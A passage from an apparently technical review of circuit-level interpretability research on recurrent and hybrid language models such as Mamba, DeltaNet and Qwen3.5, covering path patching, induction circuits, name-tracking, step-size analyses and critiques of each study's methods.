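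However, a layer doesn't have to be nonlinear in its state to escape the limit. Merrill and colleagues prove that a linear recurrence with a full transition matrix computed from each input can also solve the swap problem, and in their experiments one layer of it learned the task. The bilinear recurrences of Ebrahimi and Memisevic are of this kind. Their matrix products depend on the order of the matrices, as following swaps requires. In such a layer, token s still contributes one term, multiplied by matrices that depend only on the inputs after s.

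The limit applies to transitions that become diagonal under one fixed change of basis. Mamba-3's rotations have this form over the complex numbers, so the argument probably covers them. RWKV-7 and Gated DeltaNet don't meet the conditions of the proof, because their transition matrices don't commute.

The limit may matter less at practical lengths. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) cites proofs that a transformer can solve many such problems if its depth grows with the logarithm of the text's length. Each doubling of the length then requires only a fixed number of extra layers.

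### Whether nonlinear recurrences will return

Few large recurrent models currently have gates that depend on their own state, mainly because such layers can't process the tokens of a text in parallel, which slows training. xLSTM 7B has no sLSTM layers, so an analysis of it can ignore this kind of feedback.

In 2024, Merrill and colleagues still considered it unclear how to parallelise a recurrence with a nonlinear state update. *ParaRNN* (2025) reports that this can be done even at scale, and that classical recurrent networks trained with its method perform competitively with modern architectures without losing training efficiency. If developers adopt such methods, they will have less reason to keep their recurrences linear.

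Newton's method shows how a nonlinear recurrence can be trained in parallel, and it has a by-product that is useful for interpretability. The method starts with a guess for the states at all tokens and replaces the update at each token with its linear approximation around that guess. The resulting recurrence is linear in its state, so it can be solved for all tokens in parallel. The solution becomes the next guess, and the process repeats until the states stop changing.

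At that point the states are exact, and the last linear approximation has a matrix of derivatives, J_t, for each token. The product J_t ⋯ J_{s+1} gives the effect of a small change in the state at token s on the state at token t, including all the routes through the gates in between. It plays the same role as the product of decays in Mamba, but it is usually a full matrix, it holds only for small changes to one text, and it adds up the thousands of routes that Lu and colleagues separated.

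## What have circuit analyses of trained recurrent models found?

Circuit studies of trained recurrent models have mostly dealt with Mamba, and they rarely use a path expansion. Researchers usually change an activation in the running model and measure how the output changes. The measured change includes effects that pass through later gates, which a fixed-gate expansion leaves out, but it doesn't show how the weights produce those effects.

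### Induction within one layer

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2024) studied how Mamba-130M completes a repeated pair, predicting B after the sequence A B … A. In a transformer, an induction head does this using the output of a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

The paper includes what it calls a brief mathematical framework of Mamba circuits. It gives equations for the convolution, the state update and the output gate, but leaves the decay and the write term as unspecified functions of the input. It doesn't multiply layers out into paths. The framework's main use is to name the activations that the experiments change.

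The experiments use path patching, which takes three runs of the model. The first run uses the original text, and the second uses a corrupted copy, such as one with B replaced by another token. The third run uses the original text, but the researchers insert one activation from the corrupted run. They let this change reach the output only along chosen routes and hold all other activations at their values from the first run. If the logit of B drops sharply, the model depends on the information carried from that activation along those routes.

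Wang and colleagues tested five distances between the two As, from 8 to 128 tokens, with 128 random sequences at each distance. The table shows the range of average drops across the five distances.

| Activation replaced | Drop in the logit of B |
|---|---|
| Layer 17's state just before the second A | 8.1 to 10.2 |
| Layer 20's state just before the second A | 0.7 to 2.0 |
| Input to layer 17's recurrence at the token after B | 9.1 to 16.8 |
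| Input to layer 17's convolution at B | 9.1 to 15.2 |
| Input to layer 17's convolution at the first A (with A corrupted) | 8.3 to 11.4 |

Wang and colleagues describe the other layers' states as mostly irrelevant, but patching layer 12 lowered the logit by 2.2 and 1.9 at the two longest distances, more than patching layer 20 did. At shorter distances, layer 12's effect was small and changed sign, so its role is unclear.

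The last three rows show where A and B come together. Before the convolution, the information is at A and B. Afterward, almost all of it is at the token after B. The convolution has therefore moved A forward by two tokens and B by one, and the layer writes both into its state together at that token.

This replaces K-composition. In a transformer, the previous-token head writes A into the stream at B, and a later head's key matrix reads it there. In Mamba, the convolution does the previous-token head's work within the same layer, and the write vector acts as the key. Let f_0 and f_2 hold the convolution's weights for the current token and for the token two back, with one entry per channel. If we ignore the SiLU, the decay and normalisation, the second A matches the first through the matrix

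W_inᵀ diag(f_0) W_Cᵀ W_B diag(f_2) W_in

Here W_Cᵀ W_B corresponds to the later head's QK matrix, and diag(f_2) W_in corresponds to the earlier head's OV matrix. The convolution can only rescale each channel before adding the tokens together, so the layer probably keeps A and B separate by using different channels for them.

Replacing layer 17's state before the second A fits the fixed-gate expansion exactly. The layer's own gates depend only on its input, so this patch leaves them unchanged, and the change in the layer's output is a linear function of the change in its state. Patching the input to the recurrence fits less closely, because that input also sets the write vector and the step size.

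In a Mamba-2 head, such a patch changes both what the token writes into the state and how much it erases of what older tokens wrote. *Sightline* (2026), a paper on tracing data flow through applications built on language models, separates these two effects. The second occurs even if no later token reads this one.

### When Mamba needs the convolution

*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) compared small models of several architectures on associative recall. Each text listed 32 key–value pairs and then repeated one of the keys.

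The researchers corrupted the relevant key in the list, which made the model's answer wrong. They then restored the original activation between the first and second layers at a single token. If restoring it at the value token corrects the answer, the first layer has already stored the key there, as in a transformer's induction circuit. If restoring it at the final key token corrects the answer, the first layer has already retrieved the value. The table shows the probability of the correct answer for models of width 256.

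| Architecture | Original text | Key corrupted | Restored at the value | Restored at the final key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 100.0% | 4.8% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 84.7% |
| Hyena | 29.9% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 29.9% |
| H3 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

Based alternates short convolutions with linear attention, and it stores the key at the value's position, as softmax attention does. Mamba and DeltaNet perform the whole task in the first layer. H3 failed this version of the task, although it was nearly perfect on Fu and colleagues' version.

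Arora and colleagues then looked inside the ten of their Mamba models that had learned the task to some degree. In nine of them, the first layer's convolution carried the key to the token after the value, which in this task is the next key in the list. Wang and colleagues found the same late writing in a language model. Mamba failed to learn the task at all when the convolution was removed or shortened to a single token.

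Mamba models without a convolution still learned a different task, Associative Treecall, in which a grammar generates the texts and the two associated tokens need not be adjacent. At width 256, these models gave the correct answer a probability of 93.4%. Restoring the activation at the value repaired most of the damage, so the first layer had stored the key there and the second layer had retrieved it. In an expansion, this circuit would appear as K-composition through the second layer's write vector.

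Mamba-3 has no short convolution, so language models built on it may use a two-layer circuit of this kind, unless its three-term recurrence performs the same function as a short convolution. None of the studies discussed here examines a trained Mamba-3.

*Beyond State Capacity* (2026) finds that Mamba can fail to retrieve information selectively even when the question comes first and the size of the state is not the limit.

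### Names in a larger model

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied a 48-layer model with 370 million parameters in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*. In a typical prompt, three friends, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, go to an office, and the next sentence breaks off after "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to". The right continuation is "Lucas". The model was right about 96% of the time.

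Replacing one layer's input at one token with its value from a corrupted prompt had the largest effects in layers 0 and 39. To find out which layers move information between tokens, the researchers corrupted the convolution inputs of every layer, then restored the most helpful layer at each step until accuracy reached about 90%. Across different prompt templates and corruptions, every set of restored layers included 15 and 39, and layer 39 was always restored first. Layer 0 was missing from 82% of the sets, so it seems to mostly process each token separately.

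Layer 39 also writes names one token late. The researchers patched the parts of its convolution that read from different distances, and the part that mattered was the one reading one token back, at the token after each name. They also noticed that the convolution's weight for three tokens back was always zero, probably because of a bug in Mamba's training code, so it spans three tokens instead of four.

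Wang and colleagues saw the same delay on this task in Mamba-130M. Neither team knows why it occurs. It doesn't seem necessary for matching, since Koren and colleagues' simplified layer did without it. That layer's convolution spans only two tokens, so it had to join each key and value at the value token.

To test how layer 39 represents names, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso averaged the input to its recurrence at the token after each name. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's changed the model's preferred answer more than 95% of the time. One would expect this if each name contributes a separate term to the state, but the swap also changes the write vector and step size, so the test doesn't isolate that term. The researchers also plotted the step sizes to see where the layer added or removed information, but didn't find the plots very insightful.

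The averages were interchangeable among the first three names in a prompt but much less so with the two repeated names. Layer 39's convolution doesn't reach back far enough to detect that a name is repeated, so some earlier layer must have marked the repetition. The study doesn't explain how.

The researchers also used edge attribution patching, which estimates from gradients how much each connection between layers matters. They then pruned further with an automated search, and the remaining graph reached 88% accuracy on new prompts. But most layers up to layer 40 still received names directly from the embedding, and the graph doesn't show what any of them does with a name. The later part of the circuit is simpler. Removing all of layer 39's outgoing connections except those at the final token lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%.

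### Tracing a feature to a word

*Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits* comes closer to using an expansion. The post studies a four-layer Mamba trained on simple children's stories. The author trained a transcoder for each layer, a separate network that approximates the layer's output as a sum of a few features.

After "I'm so", the model predicts words such as "excited". After "I like to eat toasts for breakfast. I'm so", it predicts "hungry", and one feature in layer 1 becomes strongly active. Switching on this feature after "I'm so" alone changed the top prediction from "excited" to "hungry". The author then used the fixed-gate formula to trace the feature to a single channel of layer 0, channel 920, reading from the word "eat".

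The intervention is good evidence about what the feature does, but it doesn't test the path back to "eat". The prompt also contains "toasts" and "breakfast", and the post doesn't describe replacing any of these words or switching off channel 920.

To keep the tracing simple, the post replaces the output gate with a ratio of activations, as it does the convolution. The author calls this "a brute approximation" and says it holds when the recurrence does most of the mixing between tokens. It discards several things:

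- **Neighbouring tokens.** The trace can't follow the convolution back to them. In Wang and colleagues' induction circuit, it would credit the token after B and miss both A and B.
- **The position of the gate.** As written, the formula takes the gate's ratio at the source token, here "eat". The layer actually applies its gate at the token that reads from the state.
- **The cause of the gate's value.** The ratio records how far the gate was open, but not which earlier words opened it.

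The ratio for the convolution can also be misleading when a channel starts near zero. If the convolution raises the channel's value from 0.01 to 0.5, the trace multiplies the contribution by 50, although nearly all of the new value came from other tokens.

The approximation may do little harm for "hungry", which depends only on whether a food word is present. It would be a poor choice for circuits that depend on word order.

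*DeltaTrace* (2026) follows contributions into the gates of Gated DeltaNet. It compares the model's activations on a text with those on a reference input and divides the difference in each readout among values, keys, queries and gates. A change in a product can be divided in more than one way, because a value's effect can be measured with the gate at its original or its reference setting. *DeltaTrace* averages two such decompositions with equal weight. It gives a score for each input token on a single text, similar to contextual decomposition for LSTMs.

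### Looking for circuits in the step sizes

Step sizes have no counterpart in attention, so they are a natural place to look for circuits specific to Mamba. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report a bottleneck in layer 20 of Mamba-130M. They split the model's parameters into sparsely used components and used entropy to measure how widely each layer spreads its computation over them. Layer 20 scored 1.19, compared with 1.02 for layer 19 and 0.92 for layer 21. They attribute much of the bottleneck to the bias b in the step size, softplus(W_Δ u_t + b).

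This bias is the only part of the step size that doesn't depend on the input. It sets how quickly each channel forgets by default, so it can't by itself select one token over another. Removing it changed 45% of the model's predictions, but a large effect is unsurprising. Mohan and colleagues put typical step sizes between about 0.01 and 0.1. If the input-dependent part is near zero, setting the bias to zero makes the step size softplus(0), or 0.69. A state entry with A = −1 would then keep 50% of its contents per token instead of more than 90%.

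The paper also reports a divergence of 813 between the model's predictions before and after the removal. That number is hard to interpret because replacing a confident prediction with a uniform guess over 50,000 tokens gives a divergence of at most 10.8 nats.

Mohan and colleagues then searched layer 20 for directions whose activity varied with the step size. They selected 668 of 768, too many to be a narrow bottleneck. Multiplying 435 of these by 5 and another 155 by 2 improved results by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. For Mamba, the paper reports a gain of 17.5% on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval. But in the paper's comparison of steering targets, the chosen intervention scored 72.5%, the same as the unmodified model, and steering other layers or directions scored lower.

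They also trained a modified Mamba from scratch, and it did better on long texts. But they made several changes at once and didn't test them separately, so the improvement doesn't confirm the account of the step size.

Jiang and Zhang (2026) give a more direct reason for caution in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*. They picked out Mamba-2 heads with unusually large step sizes at newlines and at the start of a text. Suppressing these heads' output raised the loss by 1.5 to 7.3 nats and reduced the model's score at finding a fact hidden in 1,024 tokens from 30 out of 30 to 0. But perturbing the step sizes themselves changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats. Suppressing a second set of heads, chosen for their high activations and barely overlapping the first, had at least as large an effect.

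The step sizes thus identified important heads in Mamba-2 but didn't show why they were important. In the original Mamba, the channels selected by the same approach did carry the causal effect. A table of erasure scores computed from Mamba-2's weights would have the same limitation, so researchers would also need to intervene on the step sizes.

In an informal experiment, a simplified Mamba layer was trained to decide whether the sum of two numbers was divisible by a large prime. The model first memorised its training examples and only later answered new ones correctly. As it did so, its gate activations became more similar across inputs, and a decomposition of them differed somewhat between even and odd sums. The author had expected a difference because of a mistaken belief that an even sum can't be divisible by a large prime (twice the prime is even).

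The experiment did not identify an algorithm for the task and included no causal tests. Its layer updated its state only once, so the results provide little evidence about decays over a sequence. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports a more specific structure in other recurrent networks trained on modular addition. This structure is similar to the few frequencies found in the bilinear layer that learned the same task.

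### What the weights could add

Very little of this evidence about language models comes from reading weights. The hunger circuit uses fixed feature directions, but those directions were derived from data. Its links between tokens are mixing weights recorded while the model runs. Mohan and colleagues decompose parameters but use text and ablations to decide which ones matter.

Induction in Mamba-130M would be a good test case for weight-based analysis, because the patching results lead to specific predictions about the weights. Layer 17 should compute its write vector mainly from channels whose convolution weight is large for two tokens back, since those carry A. The channels that raise the logit of B should have large convolution weights for one token back. The match matrix above should also have mostly positive eigenvalues, as Elhage and colleagues found for the corresponding matrix in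 transformers. Wang and colleagues report none of these checks. The SiLU would make the results approximate, but the convolution weights are constants and can be inspected directly.

### Hybrids and Gated DeltaNet

In a hybrid model, a recurrent layer can also form a circuit with an attention layer. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) found such a circuit in Qwen3.5, which has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer, and in Granite 4.0, which combines Mamba-2 with a few attention layers. The models read eight dictionary entries, such as "mango=wood", and then answered a question about one key.

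In the 32-layer Qwen3.5-9B, the researchers cut the model off after successive layers and found that retrieval stayed at chance until they included layer 19, an attention layer. They then ran a prompt about a different key and copied the final-token output of the three recurrent layers just before layer 19 into the original run. This made the model answer the other prompt's question in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the prompt format.

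Further interventions showed that these recurrent layers mainly affect the attention layer's query, not the keys of the dictionary entries. In Elhage and colleagues' terms, this is Q-composition, with recurrent layers in place of the earlier head. The attention score is linear in the query, apart from normalisation, so this step could be expanded algebraically even though the recurrent layers contain gates.

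Removing the same three layers reduced the attention layer's weight on the correct entry from 0.83 to 0.06, but accuracy stayed at 100% because later attention layers recovered the answer. In the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B and Granite 4.0-1B, which lack this redundancy, removing the corresponding layers lowered accuracy to 13% and 0%, respectively. Measuring only accuracy after removing components would therefore have missed the circuit in the larger model.

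The first three recurrent layers of Qwen3.5-9B have a simpler role in this task. Without them, the model almost never answered correctly. When Zeng and colleagues replaced all three with a single fixed linear map applied to each token separately, accuracy returned to 100%, so the task does not require these layers' recurrence or gating. The same replacement raised perplexity on ordinary text from 10.6 to 44.7, so the layers do more there.

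*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) looked for heads whose output steers a model towards a task. In both hybrids it studied, steering worked mainly through the attention layers. This is compatible with the previous finding, which seems to give recurrent layers a larger role, because a recurrent layer can determine what an attention layer retrieves without carrying the answer itself.

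### RWKV and xLSTM

There seems to be no published circuit analysis of a trained RWKV or xLSTM language model. The circuit evidence for Gated DeltaNet comes from hybrid models and from Arora and colleagues' small models of its predecessor, DeltaNet.

The closest substitute for a circuit analysis of RWKV is a comparison of features in two other models. Wang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Mamba-130M and on Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same data. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly over a million tokens. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different random seeds and 0.81 between two autoencoders trained on the same model. Individual neurons showed almost no similarity between the architectures.

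The scores suggest that changing the architecture affects the features little more than changing the seed does. But the best matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, which any language model would need. The comparison also favours Mamba slightly, because its 24 layers provided twice as many candidate features as Pythia's 12. And similar features can come from different circuits, as the two forms of induction show.

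A 169-million-parameter RWKV-4 model scored slightly lower than Mamba, but Wang and colleagues didn't repeat the induction experiments on it. Doing so would be informative because RWKV's token shift spans only two tokens. A single RWKV layer could join A and B at B's position, but it couldn't write them one token later, as Mamba does, unless an earlier layer had already moved A.
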